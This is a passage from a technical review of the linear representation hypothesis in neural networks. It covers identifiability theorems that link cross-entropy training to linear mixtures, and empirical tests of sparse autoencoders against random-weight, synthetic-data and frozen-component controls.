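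One argument against the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can follow a rule without containing anything that represents the rule. A network might make only legal knight moves in chess because many small mechanisms together produce them. Searching its activations for a direction that represents the rule would then fail, even though the network follows it.

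Smith also separates both forms from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. For example, a network could represent a counter for an internal loop as a direction. The counter would be a variable in the computation but would not match any property of the text, so an uninterpretable component is not by itself evidence against linear representation.

A claim about "all features" also needs a definition of a feature, and Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify as much as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network represents but people don't yet understand. They prefer the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they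 admit that this is slightly circular. None of the three definitions provides a list of sources to check against a real model.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that mentioned the hypothesis by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They found that many of these papers simply assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. They argue that most uses amount to the weak form, which is very hard to refute. For example, some models lay out the days of the week in a circle rather than along a direction, but a defender can reply that the weak form only claims that some features are directions. A transformer's token embeddings also make the weak form true by construction.

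The strong form is easier to refute, but how easy depends on the wording. Lee and colleagues restate it as a claim about all features, so a single exception disproves it. Smith's version allows exceptions, so a critic would have to show that they are common, which again requires a list of features to count.

### Black or white, mine or yours

To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues propose stating it for one feature at a time, and specifying the model, the layer and the dataset. Let $h(x)$ be the activation vector for input $x$ at the chosen layer, and $y(x)$ the value of the feature. The model linearly represents the feature if there are a matrix $B$ and an offset $c$ such that

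$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell\big(Bh(x)+c,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error, $D$ is the distribution of inputs in the dataset, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. All of these must be fixed before the claim can be true or false.

Analogy tests add and subtract word vectors to complete patterns such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", and the results can depend heavily on the dataset. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests but below 30% on a larger benchmark with other relations.

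Lee and colleagues illustrate why the choice of feature matters with a 2023 experiment by Nanda and others, who used linear probes to try to read the board from the activations of a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer.

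Activations can determine a disc's colour without representing it linearly. Let $r$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is the product $rt$. If the network stores $r$ and $t$ along separate directions, the colour can be worked out from the activations, but no weighted sum of $r$ and $t$ equals their product. If all four combinations of $r$ and $t$ are equally common, the best linear estimate of the colour from them is no better than a guess.

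The same activations thus represent the board almost linearly when squares are labelled "mine or yours", but far from linearly when they are labelled "black or white". Testing only colour might have suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly. However, the freedom to redefine a feature after a failed test also makes the weak form hard to refute. "Mine or yours" is convincing because it is simple and suits a network that predicts the next player's move. A definition with dozens of special cases would be much less convincing if it passed the same test.

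Lee and colleagues also separate the formation of a representation from its use. The inequality above covers only formation, which means that the feature can be read from the activations. To show use, a researcher has to change the representation and check that the output changes accordingly. For example, they could add a "male to female" vector and see whether the model becomes more likely to output "queen" than "king". A probe cannot show use, because later layers may not use the information it reads.

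The definition makes claims about individual features testable, but it does not test whether activations are sums. It requires a linear readout, so it is a version of accessibility that uses average error instead of worst-case error. The vector $(f, f^2)$ passes even though it is not a linear mixture. The two features in one dimension are a linear mixture, but they fail if the tolerance is strict.

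### What each version fixes

ICA makes stronger assumptions about the coefficients than any of the hypotheses about language models do. The table compares them.

| Version | Fixed directions | Contributions add | Sparse | Distribution of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ICA | Yes, as many as dimensions | Yes | Not required | Independent, at most one Gaussian |
| Toy network's data | Yes, once trained | Yes | Yes | Independent |
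| Linear representation with at most $k$ active features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Strong form | For all or nearly all features | Usually assumed | Open | Open |
| Weak form | For some features | Open for the rest of the vector | Open | Open |
| Linear readout of one feature | Not required | Not required | Open | Whatever the dataset contains |

The clearest difference from ICA is that linear representation does not require features to be statistically independent. Elhage and colleagues use independent features in most of their toy experiments because this case is easier to analyse, but they expect many real features to be correlated. They also call features "independently understandable", meaning that what one feature represents does not depend on the values of the others. Features can meet this condition and still be correlated, as with "is in French" and "contains accented letters",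 which often occur together. If the components of real activations are statistically dependent, this counts against ICA's model but not against linear representation.

Sparsity is less closely tied to superposition than the toy results suggest. Elhage and colleagues define superposition by the geometry of the directions alone. Sparsity explains why overlapping directions would be worthwhile, and it makes recovery possible, but a network could in principle have overlapping directions and dense coefficients, although interference would then be heavy.

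The hypotheses are also incomplete as generative models. The toy setup specifies how often each feature is active and with what values, so one can generate artificial data from it. Garg and colleagues specify only which vectors are possible, those combining at most $k$ of the $n$ directions, and not how often each occurs. This is still a restriction if $k$ is small, though it leaves open whether only one set of directions fits the data. In a space of 512 dimensions, allowing only 20 active features excludes almost every vector, even with a million directions to choose from, provided that the sum has to be exact. An SAE's reconstruction is approximate, so how much error a researcher tolerates matters as much as $k$.

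## Why would training make activations a linear mixture?

None of these versions explains why a network would store features as sums. One explanation is that hidden variables such as topic, language and tense shape what people write, and a network has to infer their values to predict text well. Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, the network's activation vectors are then a linear function of those variables. The activations would therefore be a mixture of sources that exist before the network processes the text.

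### Word vectors

The idea predates large language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which an algorithm computes from how often words occur near each other. In many embeddings, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", though nothing in the algorithm requires this. Sanjeev Arora and others explained the pattern with a generative model of text. As Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, a hidden vector drifts over the surface of a sphere as the text proceeds. The more closely a word's vector lines up with the hidden vector, the more likely the word is to appear.

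Arora and others extended this account to ambiguous words. The word "spring" has one vector for the season, the coil and the source of water. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the three senses would have had as separate words. If so, sparse coding should be able to separate the senses, and they tried this on GloVe vectors. They measured the result with a "police lineup" test, in which people pick out a word's true senses from a set that includes false ones. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists this work among the early cases in which sparse coding made word vectors easier to interpret.

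An embedding has one vector per word, but a language model computes a new vector for every position in a text, so explaining the structure of those vectors takes a different argument. That argument starts from the model's output.

### Two models that make the same predictions

After the last layer, a language model compares its activation vector $h(x)$ for the text $x$ with a fixed output vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the dot products into probabilities:

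$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{h(x)\cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h(x)\cdot u_{y'}}}.$$

For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot(u_a-u_b).$$

However nonlinear the earlier layers are, these log-ratios depend linearly on the last activation vector.

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) use this to prove that if two models make the same predictions, an invertible linear map turns the last activation vectors of one into those of the other, provided their output vectors are varied enough. Take two such models with two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of three tokens. The first model's output vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Suppose that after some text, both models give the second and third tokens log-probability ratios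 of 2 and 1 relative to the first token. The first model can only produce these values with the activation vector (2, 1), and the second only with (1.5, 0.5). For any text, if the first model has the vector $(h_1, h_2)$, the second must have $(h_1 - h_2/2,\; h_2/2)$, which is a linear function of the first model's vector.

The general proof works the same way. In $d$ dimensions, choose $d$ pairs of tokens and collect the differences between their output vectors as the columns of a matrix, $L$ for one model and $L'$ for the other. Equal predictions mean that $L'^{T}h'(x) = L^{T}h(x)$ for every text. If both matrices are invertible, then

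$$h'(x) = (L'^{T})^{-1}L^{T}\,h(x).$$

The matrix in front of $h(x)$ does not depend on the text, so a single linear map connects the two models everywhere.

Invertibility requires at least $d+1$ tokens whose output vectors differ in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition and consider it mild, since vectors with random initial weights almost never fail it by coincidence. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens usually meets it easily. Image classifiers can fail it because they may have too few classes. ResNet-50, a standard vision network, has 2,048 dimensions before its output but only 1,000 classes.

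Roeder and colleagues also compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they looked for the linear maps that made the two sets of activation vectors correlate most strongly. The last layers matched much better than three earlier layers. The theorem does not strictly apply to this comparison, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions. The result suggests that activations still tend to match up to a linear map when the theorem's conditions hold only roughly.

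The theorem shows only that the last activation vector is a linear recoding of the log-ratios between next-token probabilities. It would hold even if no hidden variables had generated the text, so agreement between models is not yet evidence of sources.

### From agreement to recovery

To get from agreement to recovery, one has to assume something about how the data arose. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, study a classifier, which predicts a label instead of a token. In their generative model, each class $k$ has a fixed vector $v_k$ on a sphere. The sources of one example form a vector $s$ on the same sphere, which is more likely to lie near the vector of its class:

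$$p(s\mid k)\propto e^{\kappa\, v_k\cdot s}.$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how tightly each class clusters. An unknown function then maps $s$ to a data point, such as an image. This function can be highly nonlinear, but it must be continuous and must never map two different source vectors to the same data point.

If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-ratio between classes $a$ and $b$ as $\kappa(v_a - v_b)\cdot s$. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label, and this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. At the optimum, therefore,

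$$h(x)\cdot(u_a-u_b) = \kappa\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot s$$

for every pair of classes. This is the equation from the two-model proof, with the true sources in the place of the second model. With enough different classes it follows that $h(x) = As$ for some invertible matrix $A$, which is exactly the linear mixing model.

Nonlinear ICA cannot in general undo an unknown function from independence alone. Here the labels supply the missing information, so the function drops out. The labels do not have to name the sources, since Reizinger and colleagues prove the same result for a network that learns to give every training image its own arbitrary label.

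The proof depends on the log-probability of the sources being linear in $s$, just as the softmax logits are linear in $h$. If the classes were instead Gaussian clusters of different widths, the true log-ratios would contain squares of the sources, and the network would need something like $(f, f^2)$, which is not a linear mixture.

In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the true sources with five dimensions, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with twenty. It explained only 65.5% when the classes clustered very tightly. Replacing the assumed distribution with a Gaussian made almost no difference, while a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, lowered the figure to 85.4%. So some violations of the assumptions do little harm, but the decline from five to twenty dimensions is worrying for networks that have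 thousands.

In artificial images, the sources are known because a program drew the pictures, and most of them were easy to read linearly from trained networks' activations. In one data set, an object's size correlated at 0.99 with a linear estimate from a convolutional network's activations and at 0.21 with one from the raw pixels. For photographs, Reizinger and colleagues had only human-annotated properties, which they say are probably not the true sources. Linear classifiers could predict most of these properties better than chance, although some, such as brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks.

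### Probabilities as sources

Text calls for a different generative model, because words are discrete and a passage often leaves its own meaning uncertain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the text so far and the next token. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, but the text and the next token are related only through them. For every combination of concept values, Bayes' rule then gives

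$$\log p(y\mid x) = \log p(y\mid c) + \log p(c\mid x) - \log p(c\mid x,y).$$

The next step is to average this equation over the combinations, weighting each by $p(c\mid y)$, and to subtract the same average for a reference token. The left side becomes a log-ratio, which is linear in $h(x)$. On the right, the first term is now a constant that does not depend on the text. The second is a sum of the values $\log p(c\mid x)$ with fixed weights, and the third is an error term. Solving for $h$, as in the earlier proofs, gives

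$$h(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c\mid x)]_c + b.$$

The sources here are the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text, rather than the concepts themselves, so a mixture of this kind encodes how likely a passage is to be French or sarcastic. These log-probabilities depend on both the text and the statistics of the language.

For the error to vanish, the text must almost determine the concepts, and different tokens must point to similar concepts. But the second condition shrinks the term of interest along with the error. If two tokens pointed to exactly the same mix of concepts, the error and the weights on $\log p(c\mid x)$ would both be zero. We can therefore tell how good the approximation is for real text only by measuring it.

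Liu and colleagues tested it on 27 pairs of expressions, each pair differing in one concept, using Llama and Pythia models. The direction between the two expressions in a pair lined up with a linear probe for the same concept and much less with probes for other concepts. This is weak support because they trained the probes on the same pairs they took the directions from.

In the first version of the theorem, $A$ has a column for every combination of concepts, or about a million columns for 20 yes-or-no concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar conditions to derive a version with one column for each value of each concept, or 40 in this example. It also points out a problem for sparse autoencoders, which assume that most coefficients are zero. The coefficients here are log-probabilities, so they are near zero for concepts that are almost certainly present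 and large and negative for those that are almost certainly absent. For example, a probability of 0.99 gives a coefficient of −0.01, while 0.001 gives −6.9. If every absent concept had the same log-probability, the constant $b$ could absorb it and leave a sparse sum, but there is no reason to expect this. The paper therefore applies the sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead of their logarithms.

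The theorem thus supports the mixing model's assumptions that sources have fixed directions and that they add together. It offers no support for independence, and it suggests that an SAE's sparsity term penalises the wrong quantity.

### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues ask whether the training method also favours linear structure. In their model, each token has a yes-or-no value for every concept, but the preceding text determines only some of these values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word refers to someone royal but not their gender, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

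Consider first the texts that leave gender open. If gender is independent of the other concepts, the log-ratio of "king" to "queen" should equal that of "man" to "woman". The theorem assumes that the model has learned this equality for all such texts, even those where neither word fits. Then

$$h(x)\cdot\big[(u_{king}-u_{queen})-(u_{man}-u_{woman})\big]=0$$

for every one of them, so the two differences are the same in all the directions that these activation vectors span. Similar arguments had already appeared in work on word embeddings.

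They fail for texts that do determine gender. One word of each pair then has a probability of zero, so the log-ratio is infinite. A softmax can only approach zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the difference between the two words' scores. Earlier work had shown that in such cases the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that separates the two groups by the widest margin. Every pair of tokens that differ only in gender poses the same separation problem, so the differences between their vectors all turn towards the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss with a single concept, first with the text vectors held fixed and then with both kinds of vector training together from a special starting point.

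If the differences are parallel for every concept, the token vectors must be sums. Changing royalty and gender one at a time leads from "woman" to "king" through either "queen" or "man". If all gender steps lie along one direction and all royalty steps along another, the two routes can end at the same vector only if their gender steps have the same length and their royalty steps do too. The vector for "king" is then the vector for "woman" plus a fixed gender step and a fixed royalty step.

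In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means exactly parallel). This held even when the dependencies between concepts were randomly generated, so it did not require the independence that the first argument relies on. In LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept were noticeably aligned, but less than in the simulations. Differences for separate concepts were close to perpendicular, which Jiang and colleagues also count as evidence for the theory. However, Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions.

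### Joining the proofs to sparse coding

Sources recovered only up to a linear map are still mixed, so Klindt and colleagues propose sparse coding as the next step. In their account, training makes the activations a linear function of the hidden variables, and sparse coding then recovers the variables themselves. This is possible in principle if few variables are active at once and the network has enough dimensions. Since nobody knows the true variables, a final check is to test how well people can interpret the recovered components.

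In one illustration, a vision network received pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activation vectors for the two single-object pictures resembled the vector for the combined picture. Over ten such examples, this resemblance was stronger than the resemblance between the two single-object vectors, but raw pixels showed no such effect. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so it cannot distinguish a sum from an average.

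The first two steps are not yet compatible, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues applies to as many sources as dimensions, spread densely over a sphere, while sparse coding is meant for sparse sources that outnumber the dimensions. This mismatch is hard to fix by adjusting the proof. If the true log-ratios vary with 10,000 sources in independent ways, a network with 1,000 dimensions before its output cannot reproduce them all, because its log-ratios can vary in only 1,000 independent ways. The network therefore can never reach the optimum that the theorem assumes. The theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* does allow more sources than dimensions, but its sources are log-probabilities, which are not sparse.

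### Do language models meet the conditions?

All the recovery theorems assume that hidden variables generated the data. Klindt and colleagues call this assumption somewhat controversial and compare it to positing an ideal Platonic reality. They note that one can also start from features that some function extracts from the data, provided that the network ignores the same details as that function. This leaves open whether such a feature would count as a genuine source. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that interpretability researchers have no true concept labels to check a recovery against.

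The variables must also vary separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method with a valid guarantee would then recover some quantity other than sentiment or topic. A large vocabulary does not help, because the diversity condition concerns the model's output vectors, not the range of situations in the text.

Real training never quite reaches the optimum, and a low loss doesn't guarantee accurate log-ratios between token probabilities. Suppose a token has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in ten thousand. This adds only about 0.0001 to the expected loss at that position, but the token's log-ratio to a common token is wrong by 4.6. The proofs rely on exact log-ratios, so a model can predict text very well and still have last-layer vectors that are far from the linear function the proofs describe.

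The proofs for language models also cover only the layer just before the output, because only that layer's vector enters the softmax formula. Lee and colleagues find that experiments tend to show the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. In several studies, linear probes for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle layers, as does steering, which means adding a vector to change the model's behaviour. In one model with 28 layers, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at the 15th layer. Nonlinear representations were found most often in the last layer.

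Middle layers may look more linear than the last layer partly because the last layer is used only to predict the next token. The sentiment of a review matters little if the next word is almost certainly "the", so the proofs give no reason to expect a strong sentiment direction in the last layer. Middle layers also hold information that the model will use at later positions. This would explain why they contain more information about properties like sentiment, but not why that information is represented linearly, which Lee and colleagues regard as an open problem. The theorems, which describe the last layer, therefore give little support to researchers who apply SAEs to middle layers.

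Frequency in the training data may be another condition. Lee and colleagues report a 2025 study by Merullo and others of relations such as the one between a country and its capital. The study tested whether a single linear formula,

$$h_{object} = W h_{subject} + b,$$

could turn a middle-layer vector for each country into the final-layer vector for its capital. In two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such formulas tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data and to fail for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models can know both kinds of fact well while only the first kind is linear.

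At a perfect optimum, the frequency of a text should make no difference, because the proofs require correct log-ratios for rare and common texts alike. In actual training, rare texts contribute little to the loss, so a dependence on frequency is easier to explain by limited training than by a property of the optimum. Lee and colleagues caution that the evidence is correlational and that other factors may matter. A linear formula relating two vectors is also not a mixing model for either one, because $W$ can be any matrix and the formula does not require the country's vector to be a sum of sources.

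## Do real activations fit a sparse mixture better than control data do?

The theorems do not settle whether activations are sparse mixtures, so researchers have to measure it. The obvious test is to fit one, using sparse coding or an SAE, and see how well it rebuilds the data. Researchers usually report the explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

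which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the mean $\bar x$.

A sparse mixture can also be a good fit for data that have no sparse sources. For example, keeping only the largest tenth of the entries, by absolute value, in a long vector of independent Gaussian noise explains about 44% of its variance. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can explain even more because there are more directions to choose from. An explained variance of 70% or 80% therefore means little until we know how much the same method explains on control data, which lack the structure under test.

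Some real activations can also inflate explained variance because a few entries of the residual stream become enormous at some tokens in certain language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these entries can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can then explain nearly all the variance while reconstructing the rest poorly. One SAE in the study explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan recommend removing that direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In affected models, this reduced the harm that reconstructions did to the model's predictions by up to 44%. The inflated score is a flaw in the metric and doesn't show how well a sparse mixture can fit the rest of the vector.

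### Sparser than Gaussian noise

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early comparison of real activations with control data. They fitted dictionaries by classical sparse coding and estimated how many features a typical vector needs. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, is roughly the sum of a vector's coefficients divided by the largest coefficient, so coefficients of 1, ½ and ½ count as two features. Any part of the vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild raises the value.

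They first tried the measure on artificial mixtures of 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions. The measure tracked the true sparsity up to about 20 and then levelled off. It was clearly higher for three control data sets: Gaussian noise, noise in which a few vectors were extremely long, and vectors whose entries were +1 or −1 at random. Simpler measures were less reliable at separating controls from sparse mixtures. Counting nonzero coefficients failed for the noise with long vectors, and the unnormalised loss failed for the Gaussian noise.

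The control vectors of +1s and −1s fit ICA's definition of a mixture perfectly. Each entry is an independent, non-Gaussian source with its own fixed direction, and ICA would recover all of them. They fail this test only because every source is always active. The measure therefore detects sparse mixtures but can miss other kinds.

Deng and colleagues then applied it to the token embeddings of several small BERT and TinyStories models and of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. All scored far below Gaussian noise, with more than 90% of the variance explained. In four BERT models processing Wikipedia abstracts, every layer counted as sparse, and the first and last layers were the sparsest.

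This is evidence for the mixing model, but the control is weak. The plot for real embeddings compares them with a standard Gaussian, which varies equally in every direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A Gaussian stretched in this way also needs fewer coefficients than a standard one, because a few directions hold most of its variance. Part of the gap may therefore come from ordinary correlations between entries. The measure could also miss real sparse mixtures. Deng and colleagues warn that sparse mixtures begin to look Gaussian when the features far outnumber the dimensions, as they may under superposition.

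### Transformers with random weights

An untrained network is a much more demanding control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, keeping the trained token embeddings in one version and randomising them too in another. They also used the released weights from before the first training step. In a final version, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh Gaussian noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. For each version, they trained SAEs with 32 active components per vector and 64 times as many directions as dimensions.

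To score a component's interpretability, a language model describes the text that activates it, then uses that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activate the component. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, random weights scored noticeably lower than trained weights. Reconstruction measures for random networks were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's.

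In random networks, components tended to respond to one or a handful of tokens at every layer. In trained networks, the components of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Responding to a wider range does not raise a component's interpretability score, since a narrow description such as "the word *bank*" is easy to check.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar scores. One is that the text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. If the input to a layer is a sparse mixture, $x = Dz$ plus some noise, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

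$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}.$$

The sources and their sparsity stay the same, and only the directions change. This argument covers linear steps, but something similar can happen in nonlinear networks. In a toy example with three sources in two dimensions, the data points formed distinct arms that were still visible after a random ReLU network transformed them.

The other explanation is that random networks strengthen the structure or even create it. In the toy example, fewer points lay between the arms after the transformation than before. In another experiment by Heap and colleagues, SAEs could describe sparse mixtures much more sparsely than Gaussian noise, but the difference almost disappeared once both had passed through a random network. One plausible reason is that ReLU sets about half the neurons in a random layer to zero, so the output is a sum with many of its terms missing. Heap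 and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in random transformers.

Under both explanations, the activations of a random transformer may really be close to a sparse mixture, so the result does not count against the mixing model. If the structure comes from the text, the tokens are sources that exist beforehand. The result does weaken the metrics as evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. It also limits how far a good fit can support the theories in the previous section, in which training produces the linear structure, because part of that structure may exist without training.

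Other scores do separate trained models from controls. Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models found clear differences between trained and random weights. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE components for CLIP, a vision model, with concepts people labelled in pictures. The matching scores drop sharply with an untrained SAE, or with random vectors in place of the activations.

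### Known sources that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on data they built from known sources. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity.

When all sources were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active components for each vector, which makes training less likely to reach a different solution.

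They then made the sources unequal, as features in real text probably are. The most common could appear in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four types now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent sources. A source that appears once in 300,000 vectors contributes almost nothing to the average error, so training is unlikely to find it.

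These data are sparse mixtures by construction, so the failure is evidence against the fitting method. It is also evidence against using explained variance as a metric, because SAEs that recovered 7% of the sources explained as much variance as SAEs that recovered 43%.

The test is hard in one respect, because the vectors had only 100 dimensions and storing 3,200 features with 20 active takes about 102 by the formula $k\log(n/k)$, before constant factors. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real model, using 73,728 directions of which 160 were active. The same formula gives about 980 for that case, and the model had 2,304 dimensions, so real activations may be less crowded. The test is easy in another respect, because the artificial sources are independent. On a benchmark with correlated sources, TopK again came closest to the true directions, while the other SAE types again explained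 much of the variance but recovered the true directions poorly.

An SAE's errors could come from its single-pass encoder or from its dictionary of directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this on artificial mixtures. A slower classical search identified the active sources in new combinations with at least 97% accuracy when it used the true directions. When it used directions learned by an SAE, it did no better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. Learning the dictionary is therefore the main difficulty, at least on data of this kind.

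### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also ran controls on real activations from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They left the activations unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. With a frozen decoder, the SAE keeps random directions and learns only when to use them. With a frozen encoder, it keeps random input weights and learns the directions and activation thresholds. A "soft-frozen" decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

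The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in a middle layer of Gemma, with 160 active components. The probing score is how accurately the best single component predicts a property such as sentiment or language, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test swaps components between two words, for example to change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its output for the language spoken in Paris as French.

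| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. This is nearly true for probing, and they suggest it is because a few of the tens of thousands of components will track almost any property by chance.

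"Match" overstates the reconstruction results. Across both models, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but it was significantly better at probing in only 21 and at editing in only 20. The soft-frozen SAE in the table leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, about 45% more than the trained one's 14.8%.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says they "barely move". A direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a true feature's direction meets this requirement and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically reach only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate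 that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for good scores. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the explained variance fell to 0.69, while the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. Even this stricter limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a true feature.

The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and they show that the probing score in particular is a weak metric. They do not test the mixing model, because every version of the SAE used the same real activations. A test of the mixing model would keep the SAE unchanged and replace the activations with Gaussian vectors that have the same covariances. Covariances do seem to matter, since the explained variance was 0.43 when the frozen directions were drawn uniformly from all directions and 0.57 when they were random but shared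 the activations' covariances.

### Is activation space spiky?

If activations are sparse mixtures, activation space should also have a particular shape, which researchers can look for without first learning a dictionary. When three speakers take turns, their readings lie on three lines, and the space between the lines is empty. The average of a reading from the first voice, (2, 2), and one from the second, (3, 1), is (2.5, 1.5), which is on none of the three lines. With three microphones and many speakers, two of whom talk at any moment, the readings lie on a set of planes. In general, vectors with $k$ active sources lie on a huge number of $k$-dimensional sheets that meet at the origin, which makes the space "spiky". The rest of the space is empty because a vector there would need many more than $k$ sources. Noise and variation in the number of active sources thicken the sheets, but large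 gaps remain.

The point halfway between two real activations should then usually fall in a gap. If each has 20 active sources and they share none, the midpoint has 40, each at half its strength. A trained network may also have learned to correct the small errors that interference causes. If so, slightly changing an activation should have little effect on the network's output, and changing it further should have a much larger effect.

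Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for this pattern in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the residual stream vectors of two texts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in small steps, and measured how far the final layer's output shifted. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as its last word, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For texts with similar meanings, the change was gradual. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost no jumps. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

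The control with random weights shows that training produces the plateaus. They are consistent with error correction, but they are weak evidence for a sparse mixture. A trained network must produce very different continuations in different contexts, such as "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in", and sharp switches between them would produce plateaus and jumps whatever the shape of activation space. The experiment also measures how later layers respond to a point, not whether real activations ever occur there.

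In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested the mixing model more directly by building artificial activations from SAE components. They started from a real activation in GPT-2 Small, again after the first layer, and moved it towards different kinds of target. For each kind, they recorded the distance at which the model's output changed fastest. If artificial activations resemble real ones, moving towards either should have the same effect.

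When the target was another real activation, the fastest change came after an average distance of 20.6. When the target was a random point drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariances as real activations, it came after 26.2. The fitting studies lack this control. The difference shows that real activations have structure beyond their covariances and that the network is sensitive to it.

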